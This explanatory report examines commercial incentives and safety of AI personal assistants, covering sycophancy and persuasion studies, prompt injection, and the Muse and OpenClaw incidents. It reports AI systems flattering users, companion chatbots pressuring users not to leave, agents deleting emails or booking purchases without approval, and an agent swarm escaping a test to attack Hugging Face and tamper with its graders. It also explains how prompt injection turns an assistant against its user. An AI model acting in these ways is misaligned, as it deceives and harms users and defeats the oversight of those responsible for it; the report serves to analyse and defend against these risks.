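One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts that the forum had judged against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

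Between March and August 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, three Llama models from Meta, two models from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. All have newer successors, so the 51% may not describe the assistants of late 2026.

The effects on people depend less on the particular model. In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or put things right.

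They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In two further experiments with written scenarios and 1,605 participants in total, people also judged themselves more favourably after an approving reply and were more inclined to go back to whoever had given it.

An A/B test would therefore tend to favour the approving version, even though that version left people less willing to repair a relationship. The 13% is worth treating with caution because it measures what people said they would do, and because the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved of them. Some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism, so a balanced chatbot might have lost by less. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

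### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an even more direct reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell.

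Five of the apps answered an average of 37.4% of farewells with emotional pressure, such as trying to make the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The results don't divide neatly by source of revenue. The three apps that carried advertising had rates of 59% (PolyBuzz), 57% (Talkie) and 13.5% (Chai). Replika and Character.ai, which the researchers don't list as having ads, had rates of 31% and 26.5%. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from that of their other differences. Users write the characters on some of the apps, so a clingy reply may reflect how someone wrote a character rather than a company's plan to keep people online.

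The tactics keep people in the conversation longer. In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. After an ordinary goodbye, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even after "I exist solely for you", which many people disliked, they stayed for 42 seconds.

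De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. Curiosity and anger explained the extra use better, and in a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these messages.

An assistant that runs errands has less use for such tactics, because its user mostly wants the job finished. It could still end every errand by offering to do another, which would look like an improvement if success were measured by the number of messages.

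### Sponsored advice

Shopping gives the seller of an assistant a more direct way to earn money from its influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who often read ebooks to choose one to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

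| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

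Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The score in the last column is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. Putting sponsored books first in the chat made little difference, while telling the model to promote them more than doubled the rate. Labels lowered the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. The five models didn't differ significantly, so choosing another company's model would have given a shopper little protection.

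The experiment shows what a seller could do. The models promoted the books because the researchers told them to, so the results aren't evidence that ChatGPT or Muse secretly does the same. The harm was also small, since the sponsored books were no worse on average than the rest. When people could swap their book for a dollar, those who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else.

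Shoppers can sometimes counter an assistant's bias toward sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and reports that a request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the effect in every one. But users must suspect a bias before they will think to add such a request. The paper also says that neither educating users nor comparison sites would solve the problem when the sponsored product is harmful.

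### What each source of revenue rewards

| Source of revenue | The seller gains when the user | The seller loses when the user | Behaviour this could encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Talks more and reveals what they might buy | Gets an answer quickly and leaves | Longer conversations; answers that lead towards advertisers |
| Flat subscription | Keeps paying | Cancels, or gives the assistant a lot of work | Flattery; less thorough work for heavy users |
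| Cut of purchases | Buys, especially something expensive | Decides not to buy | Dearer products; shops that pay higher fees |
| Payment per token | Runs long jobs | Moves to a cheaper model | More steps than a job needs |

A flat subscription removes the reason advertising gives a seller to stretch out conversations, but it gives the seller some reason to use a cheaper model or stop a search early. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and each errand costs the seller 40 cents to run. The seller makes $12 on a customer with 20 errands a month and loses $4 on one with 60. The most profitable customer likes the assistant enough to keep paying but rarely uses it.

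When the company that sells an assistant takes a cut of purchases, it earns money by completing the user's errand, which is an advantage over advertising. But it can also earn more by steering the user to a particular purchase. Suppose one shop sells a blender for $90 and pays the company a 2% fee, while another sells the same blender for $100 and pays 8%. The company earns $1.80 from the first shop, $8 from the second, and nothing if the assistant advises the user to repair their old blender. Meta's planned fee on purchases through Muse would create less of a conflict of interest if every shop paid the same rate.

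Advertising doesn't explain the GPT-4o case. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, and OpenAI earned most of its money from subscriptions. But OpenAI was also trying to show investors a growing number of users, which was enough to give it a reason to want people to return. Advertising probably adds to this pressure, because each extra conversation then earns money, but a company without ads can still train a model that flatters its users.

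### The rules on advertising, and who can check them

When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, let users turn off personalised ads and not sell conversations to advertisers. It also ruled out ads for people it believed to be under 18 and ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

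The experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that the promise about answers is the most important of these. An ad below a neutral answer is roughly comparable to the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, which had little effect. If advertisers could pay to change the answer itself, the result might be closer to the 61.2%.

So far companies appear to have taken the safer approach of keeping ads separate from the assistant's answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the advertising systems that companies have publicly described charge for clicks or views of a separate ad, much as search engines do. No company had disclosed an auction for a place inside the answer.

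Anthropic made a stricter promise in February 2026, in a post called *Claude is a space to think*. Claude would show no ads or sponsored links, and advertisers would have no influence on its answers. Anthropic argued that advertising would give it a reason to keep people talking when a short conversation might help them more. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing the policy, and said it would explain why if it did.

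Such positions can change. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, less than two years before OpenAI began testing it.

Outsiders can check some of the promises by using the product. They can see whether ads are labeled and whether any appear in a conversation about depression. They could also ask the same shopping questions many times on plans with and without ads and count how often an advertiser's product comes up. If advertising raised that share from 20% to 60%, a couple of dozen conversations on each plan would probably reveal it. If the rise were from 20% to 22%, a researcher would need about 6,500 conversations on each plan to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Even then, the difference might arise because the paid plan uses a different model.

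No one outside OpenAI can check how it trains the model. The public learned that thumbs-up ratings had affected GPT-4o because OpenAI chose to publish it, and learned about the return visits because employees talked to reporters. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time spent and still choose whichever version brings people back on more days.

### Do people leave assistants that waste their time?

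The main counter-argument is that a bad assistant loses its customers. Someone who wants a refund will notice if the assistant chats instead of filing the claim, and can easily switch to a rival. On this view, return visits are a decent measure of quality.

The GPT-4o case partly supports this. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. A company that measured only the extra time people spent in the app would miss these reactions.

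But the complaints were about crude flattery. People in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the same model, and the slightly less flattering version from March stayed in use for months. When GPT-5 arrived with less flattery, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "honest", so many of them didn't know they had a reason to stop using it. In the book experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias in the chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them.

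Customers can punish an assistant for failing at an errand much more easily than for giving bad advice. Someone whose assistant says they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out what a franker answer would have led to. Personal assistants run errands and give advice, often in the same conversation, and a good record on errands may make people trust the advice more.

Companies could choose measures that better reflect the user's interest. They could ask users a month later whether they still agree with the advice, or count how many purchases users return. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction is a step towards this, but the company hasn't shown how much weight it gives it. These measures are also slower to produce results. An A/B test of return visits can give an answer within days, but a company that waits a month to ask users about advice may already have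 replaced the model that gave it.

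## What happens when assistants get access to mail and money before they are reliable?

An assistant that can only read a calendar can't do its user much good or harm. If it can also read mail, send replies and pay by card, it can handle a refund from start to finish. It can also send a private detail to a stranger or buy something the user didn't want. Each added permission makes the assistant more useful, but also makes its mistakes more harmful and gives thieves more reason to attack it.

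| Permission | What the user gains | What a mistake could do | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Finds receipts and urgent messages | Reveal a private detail to the wrong person | Personal information, password-reset codes |
| Send email | Files claims, answers invitations | Send a message the user can't take back | A way to deceive the user's friends in the user's name |
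| Pay by card | Shops and books | Make an unwanted purchase | Money |
| Control a computer | Works in almost any program | Delete files, open things the user forgot were there | Most of what the user can reach |

Permissions are most dangerous in combination. Private information can leak when an assistant can both read it and send it somewhere. Three sources of private data and two ways of sending it create six possible routes for a leak, while six sources and four ways of sending create 24. But useful errands also require combinations. An assistant needs access to both the mailbox and the shop's website to get a refund, for example. A company therefore can't ban the risky combinations without losing many of the errands people want.

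### How a stranger can give an assistant instructions

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a page, message or file so that an assistant reading it follows it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and an email from a stranger contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the latest bank statement. The assistant will usually ignore that line. If it obeys, it will use access the user granted, so the theft will look like ordinary use to the email provider.

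The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the company's rules and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions. Developers can label the outside text and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This works most of the time, but it is not guaranteed to work on any given email.

Programmers once had a similar problem with databases, because attackers could type commands into web forms. They solved it by keeping commands separate from data, so that the database never runs what a visitor types. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that language models have no such separation, and that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection the same way.

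A defence that works most of the time is weak against someone who can keep trying. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a criminal emails malicious instructions to a million people whose assistants read their mail. About 1,000 assistants would follow the instructions, and sending the emails would cost almost nothing.

Attackers can also adjust their text until it works, so tests that don't account for this make defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

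AI companies admit that they have no complete defence against prompt injection. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as susceptible to it, "like many peer models", and calls the problem an active area of research across the industry. A few months earlier, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

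Companies can still limit what a successful attack achieves. In October 2025 Meta published a guideline called the "Agents Rule of Two". It covers three abilities an agent might have: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Meta advised developers to give an agent no more than two of these unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. An assistant that handles mail needs all three, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't run unsupervised.

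Stricter designs exist, but they make the assistant less capable. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commits to a plan based on the user's request before it reads any outside text, then controls where each piece of data may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The system can guarantee that certain attacks will fail, but someone has to write the rules about where data may go. It also struggles with requests such as "do what the school's email asks", where the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a message.

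### OpenClaw's security troubles

OpenClaw, an AI agent with wide access and few safeguards, put its users at risk early in 2026. Many ran it on a computer that also held their files and passwords. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone could reach online, though some required a login. Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public library and found that 341 were malicious. Many of these posed as useful tools and tried to install software that steals passwords.

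Some of the damage involved no attacker. In February Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act without her approval. It began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She said the inbox was so large that the software summarised the job's history to save space, and the summary left out her instruction. She had tried the same task on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble.

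Commercial pressure can't explain much of this. OpenClaw was a free project that Peter Steinberger started by himself, and he warned users that prompt injection was an unsolved problem across the industry. Enthusiasm was enough to spread an unsafe agent quickly. But most of those users were technical people who had chosen an experimental tool, and many kept it on a separate machine. When a large company offers something similar to everyone, few of its customers will take such precautions.

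### What Meta did before the launch

Meta was modelling Muse on OpenClaw, so it had good reason to take OpenClaw's problems seriously. It says it delayed Muse for several months for safety, and Zuckerberg has since used the delay as an argument against industry-wide safety rules. Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that employees had been using the assistant since early 2026, and admits that letting it run unattended with their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned".

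The design assumes that an attacker may already have tricked the agent. Each user gets an isolated virtual machine divided into two parts. The agent works in one part with the user's files, while the passwords and safety software are in the other. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that the agent handles stand-in codes instead of the real passwords and card numbers. Separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection. Another monitor, Sentinel, checks every interaction with the outside world, and the agent can't override it.

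If a malicious email caused Muse to forward a bank statement, Sentinel could block the outgoing message before it left the machine. An attacker couldn't get the user's password from the agent, because the agent doesn't have it. These measures don't prevent prompt injection, but they could make it much less damaging. Muse also doesn't need to run on the computer where a person keeps everything else, a separation that would have prevented some of OpenClaw's worst problems.

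Meta also pays outsiders to find faults. It offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Newman and Zeff, who covered the launch for WIRED, report that Meta's own testers and a private bounty programme had already examined the system. Meta promised to let selected security firms audit a later, more private version.

This is serious security work, and Meta had a commercial reason to pay for it because it hoped to handle a billion people's mail. The bounties are cheap for Meta. A hundred awards of $300,000 would cost $30 million, less than a thousandth of its capital spending in the third quarter. Engineering time probably cost far more, and so did the delay, if safety was the reason for it. Outsiders can't easily check whether it was, because Meta could have used the same months to improve the model or find more computers.

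Meta launched Muse with known weaknesses. According to Mathrubhumi, prompt injection had sometimes got past the safeguards in tests before the launch. Sheasha warned on launch day that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though he expected the protections to make them less frequent and less harmful.

### What went wrong after the launch

Meta employees reported faults from launch week onwards, and people outside the company soon complained too. In September Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had copied 187,000 lines of messages from his Mac even though he had turned off its full-disk access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026).

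Other users received messages that seemed to belong to someone else's conversation. Late in September, a member of the Meta team that builds Muse publicly called one such report a temporary glitch that the team had resolved the same day. But employees were still reporting strange messages in November. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), published on 18 November, describes an employee who had been using Muse for news about tides and fishing weather. Muse also told him that he had $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. He had never told it about any bank account and feared it was sending him another person's balances.

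Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions for an investigation that The Straits Times carried as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety*. Employees had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, Infobae reported.

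Tests by Reuters, the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal also found that Muse could read users' Signal messages by using broad permissions the users had given at setup.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents". Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. He also said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them.

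Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to other people. Ma (2026) writes in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but the explanation he gives comes from a Meta employee. The balances were exact to the cent, which doesn't settle the question because a model can also invent exact figures. Meta has a serious data breach if it is wrong about even a few of the cases. Even if it is right and no stranger's finances leaked, a user who gets such a message can't tell that.

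The Meta employee's explanation also suggests how a commercial motive could have contributed. He said the hallucinations seemed to come from built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and that they tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. An unprompted message is useful when a price drops or a flight changes, but a model instructed to send one when nothing has happened may invent something to report.

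Meta's protections were poorly suited to many of these faults. Keeping each user on a separate machine makes it harder for one person's data to reach another, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing a bank balance. A check on dealings with the outside world may not stop a false message to the user. Muse doesn't need to break into anything to read more than a user expected if it uses a permission the user has granted. The Airbnb booking is harder to excuse, because approval before a purchase was one of the main safeguards Meta had promised.

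Testing before a launch also covers only the version being launched. Meta keeps changing Muse, and a new instruction to write to users more often could cause faults that months of earlier testing could not have found.

### How common the faults are

"Isolated incidents" can still affect many people. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 Meta employees tried Muse and 25 of them, or one in 2,000, had a serious problem. At the same rate, 5,000 of Muse's 10 million account holders would have had a serious problem.

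The true number could be much lower. Meta pointed out that employees have versions of Muse with some functions the public doesn't have, and unfinished software fails more often. The number could also be higher, since most people don't report it when something goes wrong, and nobody can report a leak they never noticed. The two dozen posts prove that the faults occurred, but they aren't enough to calculate a rate.

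It is unclear whether Muse is less safe than its rivals, because nobody has published comparable incident records for Dots, Grok Bot or Google's Tasks. Reuters could describe Muse in this detail only because it saw Meta's internal posts, and OpenAI and Google may have similar posts that no reporter has read. A company that encourages its staff to report problems will look worse if the reports get out, even when its product is safer.

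The fairest comparison may be with a slower launch of the same product. Meta opened Muse to all American adults at once and promoted it heavily to people who already used Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If it had started with 100,000 people and waited two months before letting in more, a fault that affects one person in 2,000 would have reached about 50 of them, enough for Meta to notice at least the faults that users can see. Meta would have given up some of its lead over Dots, which was probably worth far more to it than the cost of compensating a few thousand unhappy users.

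### Who bears the cost

Meta may not have to compensate these users. Its terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, The Straits Times reported. The employee with the dog would have paid an extra $688 a month, or $8,256 over a year, if he hadn't noticed the change. Meta can still choose to refund people, and courts may not always accept its terms. US law on agents is unsettled in other ways. In August a federal appeals court ruled that when an agent enters a computer system, the law treats a person as the one entering it, but it is hard to decide which person, as Techdirt explained.

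People who use Muse at least had the chance to read its terms and refuse, but the people who write to them did not. If a woman emails a friend that she has cancer, and the friend has connected Muse to her inbox, Meta's assistant can read the diagnosis. The woman doesn't know this. She can't change the settings or ask Muse to forget what it read, and if the information later turns up in the wrong conversation, she will struggle to find out why.

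Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, warned on 4 December that people who write to an agent's user "are likely to have no knowledge" that the agent exists or could read their personal data (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model*, 2026).

Other companies have started to protect themselves. Ma reported that Amazon has kept Muse out of its shop and that JPMorgan Chase won't let agents log in to customers' accounts and act for them. This probably prevents some fraud, but it also blocks errands that customers want. Ma adds that the network changes companies are making to keep agents out may be contributing to a surge in outages. If so, efforts to block assistants could also stop people who have never used one from reaching their bank.

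### Apple and Google tighten access

Apple and Google can limit every assistant at once because they control what apps may do on Macs, iPhones and Android phones. In October Apple announced it would give Mac owners more control over apps' access to their data. It said some developers had used a broad permission in ways that could put people at risk, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*.

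Apple went further on 16 November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. It sharply restricted developers' use of the tools it had built for people with disabilities, which agents had been using to operate Macs, and introduced permissions designed for agents. But permissions people had already granted stay in force, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests, Sent Employees Unexplained Bank*. So people who set up Muse before anyone had reported these problems may still be giving it the widest access unless they have changed the permissions themselves.

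Google, like Meta, emphasised that people must deliberately grant permission for an app to read their phone's notifications. It also said it was considering giving them more control over what they allow agents to do. Employees' reports suggest that an assistant can get access without the user knowingly agreeing to it. One said she "definitely" hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked, and a colleague found that one broad permission was on by default. Meta says users have to opt in.

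Clearer permission screens would help users like her but would do little for the people who write to her, because she can't consent on their behalf. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, has proposed letting apps mark themselves as off-limits to agents, with Apple and Google enforcing the limit whatever the user has agreed to. That would protect both sides of a conversation, though some people would lose help they wanted with their messages. Apps could also use the setting to shut out competitors' assistants for reasons unrelated to privacy.

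### The Irish regulator and Grok Bot

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has more influence than its size suggests, because Apple, Google, Meta, X and OpenAI all have their European headquarters there. Its December statement concerns what companies do with private messages after an agent has read them. Several companies had planned to train their models on such messages. The regulator told them this would violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and got them to commit not to do it.

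The statement names no companies, but Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, told Politico that one was X, Elon Musk's social network. In late October, X had begun training models on information that Grok Bot collected about people other than its users. This would include, for example, holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the assistant, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных о*. The regulator asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had. X didn't respond to Politico's request for comment, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*.

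The regulator acted within weeks and secured the commitments before some companies had started. X's customers were unlikely to have achieved this, since the people in the photos weren't customers and had no reason to suspect anything. But the commitments cover only training, and Sunderland told Politico that he does not object to agents operating as such, so an assistant can still read the photos and messages that other people send to its user.

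## Does competition make companies more careful or less?

The heads of two AI companies gave opposite answers to this question in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down together, arguing that commercial competition can make the risks worse. Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that customers and courts already give each company enough reason to be careful. They were mostly discussing frontier models, but Zuckerberg's main example was Muse, and both arguments apply to assistants too.

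### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei also believes that competition can make companies safer. He helped found Anthropic partly to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies try to match each other's safety practices. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how this works in hiring. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he calls the opposite effect, a commercial race to the bottom, "very real".

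Two developments convinced him in 2026 that AI companies also had to slow down. AI systems had begun to do more of the building of their successors, and he feared that progress would become too fast for people to understand and control the results. Then in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the software grading them.

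The attack did little damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with what people want, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so the evaluators can check whether the developer keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian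 ones, especially China.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying, but today's models give researchers plenty to learn from. He also argues that customers needn't lose much from a slowdown. He told a conference that companies are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could already provide, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*.

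### Zuckerberg's reply

Zuckerberg first argues that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so a company that neglects alignment will lose customers. He expects trust and alignment to become the most important differences between rival products. On this view, safety work is part of making a better product.

Zuckerberg's second point is that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. His third is that a company that needs more time can simply take it. Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators, which Meta already uses in several areas. He also wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people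 instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI developers their chips, made a similar case at the conference where Amodei spoke. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should stop and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

An independent decision has a practical advantage over a joint one. Meta knew which parts of Muse were failing and could keep working on them until they improved. An industry-wide limit might hold back a company whose product was ready, or give a company whose product wasn't ready an excuse to do only what the agreement required.

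Anthropic has also shown that a company can slow down alone. In a post quoted by Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a lead at the frontier typically lasts only about seven weeks, so such a delay could use up most of it. Amodei worries about what will happen when the next problem takes six months to solve.

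### A game with two companies

Game theory can show what each man has to assume. Suppose two companies are each about to release an assistant. Each can be careful and test longer, or be fast and release at once. If both are careful, each earns 5 (in, say, millions of dollars a month). If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins customers and earns 8, leaving 2 for its rival. If both are fast, neither gets ahead and each earns 5. A fast company also causes harm and pays *h* for its share of the damage.

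| This company's choice | It earns, if the rival is careful | It earns, if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 2 |
| Fast | 8 − *h* | 5 − *h* |

Suppose *h* is 1. If its rival is careful, a company earns 7 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it earns 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. Each company therefore does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 4, although each would have earned 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this race to the bottom a prisoner's dilemma.

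If *h* is 4, the same calculation shows that a company does better by being careful. Being fast earns it 4 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 2 against a fast one. The better choice changes at *h* = 3 because a company gains 3 by being the faster of the two and loses 3 by being the slower. When *h* is above 3, the companies are careful without any agreement, as Zuckerberg expects.

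His point about customers can be added to this example. Suppose buyers can tell which assistant is careless, so that some business worth *v* moves from a fast company to a careful one. A fast company facing a careful rival now earns 8 − *v* − *h*, and its rival earns 2 + *v*. Being careful is the better choice whenever *h* + *v* is more than 3. If *v* is 2, expected damages of just over 1 are enough to make the company careful. If customers can't see the difference, *v* is zero and expected damages must be more than 3.

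Even a large total harm won't make the companies in this game careful if they bear too little of it. If each careless release does 20 of damage but the company pays for only a twentieth of it, *h* is 1 and both companies will be fast. Each then loses 1 compared with both being careful, while everyone else loses 38 in total.

Companies may also face different values of *h*. An old company with a famous name and a lot of money to lose might expect to pay 4 for the harm, while a new one expects to pay 1. The old company then earns 2 by being careful, and the new one earns 7 by being fast. In that case competition moves customers towards the less careful company, the opposite of what Zuckerberg predicts. This is partly why Amodei wants rules that bind every frontier developer. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes a passage arguing that regulation works best because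 it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Meta's delay of Muse is consistent with Zuckerberg's view but is weak evidence for it. During the delay, OpenAI had no comparable assistant on sale and Google offered its own only to paying subscribers in the United States, so Meta probably had less to lose than usual by being careful.

### Could the companies agree to be careful?

The companies have a reason to make an agreement, because each would earn 5 instead of 4. But each could earn 7 by breaking it while the other kept it. When *h* is small, the companies gain little from the agreement and have a lot to gain by cheating, even if the agreement would spare the public a great deal of harm.

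In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield name five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. It is easier when companies trust each other, gain something from being careful together, don't lose too much if they are careful and a rival isn't, don't gain too much by cheating, and would all be harmed by a race.

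The size of the lead matters especially. If being fast against a careful rival earns only 6 before damages, and the careful company still gets 4, companies switch to careful behaviour at *h* = 1 instead of 3. Anything that makes an early lead less valuable therefore reduces the profit a company gives up by being careful. For example, tools that move an assistant's memory to a rival product let a company that launches a month late still win users from the earlier product.

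Sometimes companies would choose to be careful if they were sure their rivals would too. Suppose being fast against a careful rival earns 6, being careful against a fast one earns 2, and *h* is 2. A company that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful (5 against 4), but one that expects its rival to be fast does best by being fast (3 against 2). Both companies would prefer that both be careful, and neither wants to cheat, but they could still race if they fear that the other will be fast. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which one of four possible situations has this form. Embedded evaluators would be most useful in this situation, because a company could use them to show its rivals that it was keeping its word.

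*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related argument about powerful countries. Racing raises the risks to the country that races and makes its opponent more likely to race too, so a country that understood this might prefer to hold back. The paper therefore rejects the usual claim that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

Where cheating does pay, how long the cheat stays ahead depends on how quickly its rival finds out. With *h* = 1 in the first game, a company that secretly breaks the agreement gains 2 a month. Once its rival finds out and stops being careful too, the cheat loses 1 a month compared with keeping the agreement. If detection takes one month, the gain is gone two months later. If it takes six months, the cheat stays ahead for another year.

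Evaluators inside a company might notice in weeks, but it is harder for one country to detect what another is doing. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's third step with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks like one answering users' questions.

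### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Competitors who agree to release products more slowly can easily break competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a US court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei acknowledges the problem and wants the government to help with discussions between competitors.

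David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the slowdown is an excuse to "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). His suspicion has some economic basis. Companies that agree to release fewer models can spend less on training, and their customers have fewer alternatives to switch to. An agreement to test each model for longer would raise profits less, but an outsider may struggle to tell the two kinds of agreement apart.

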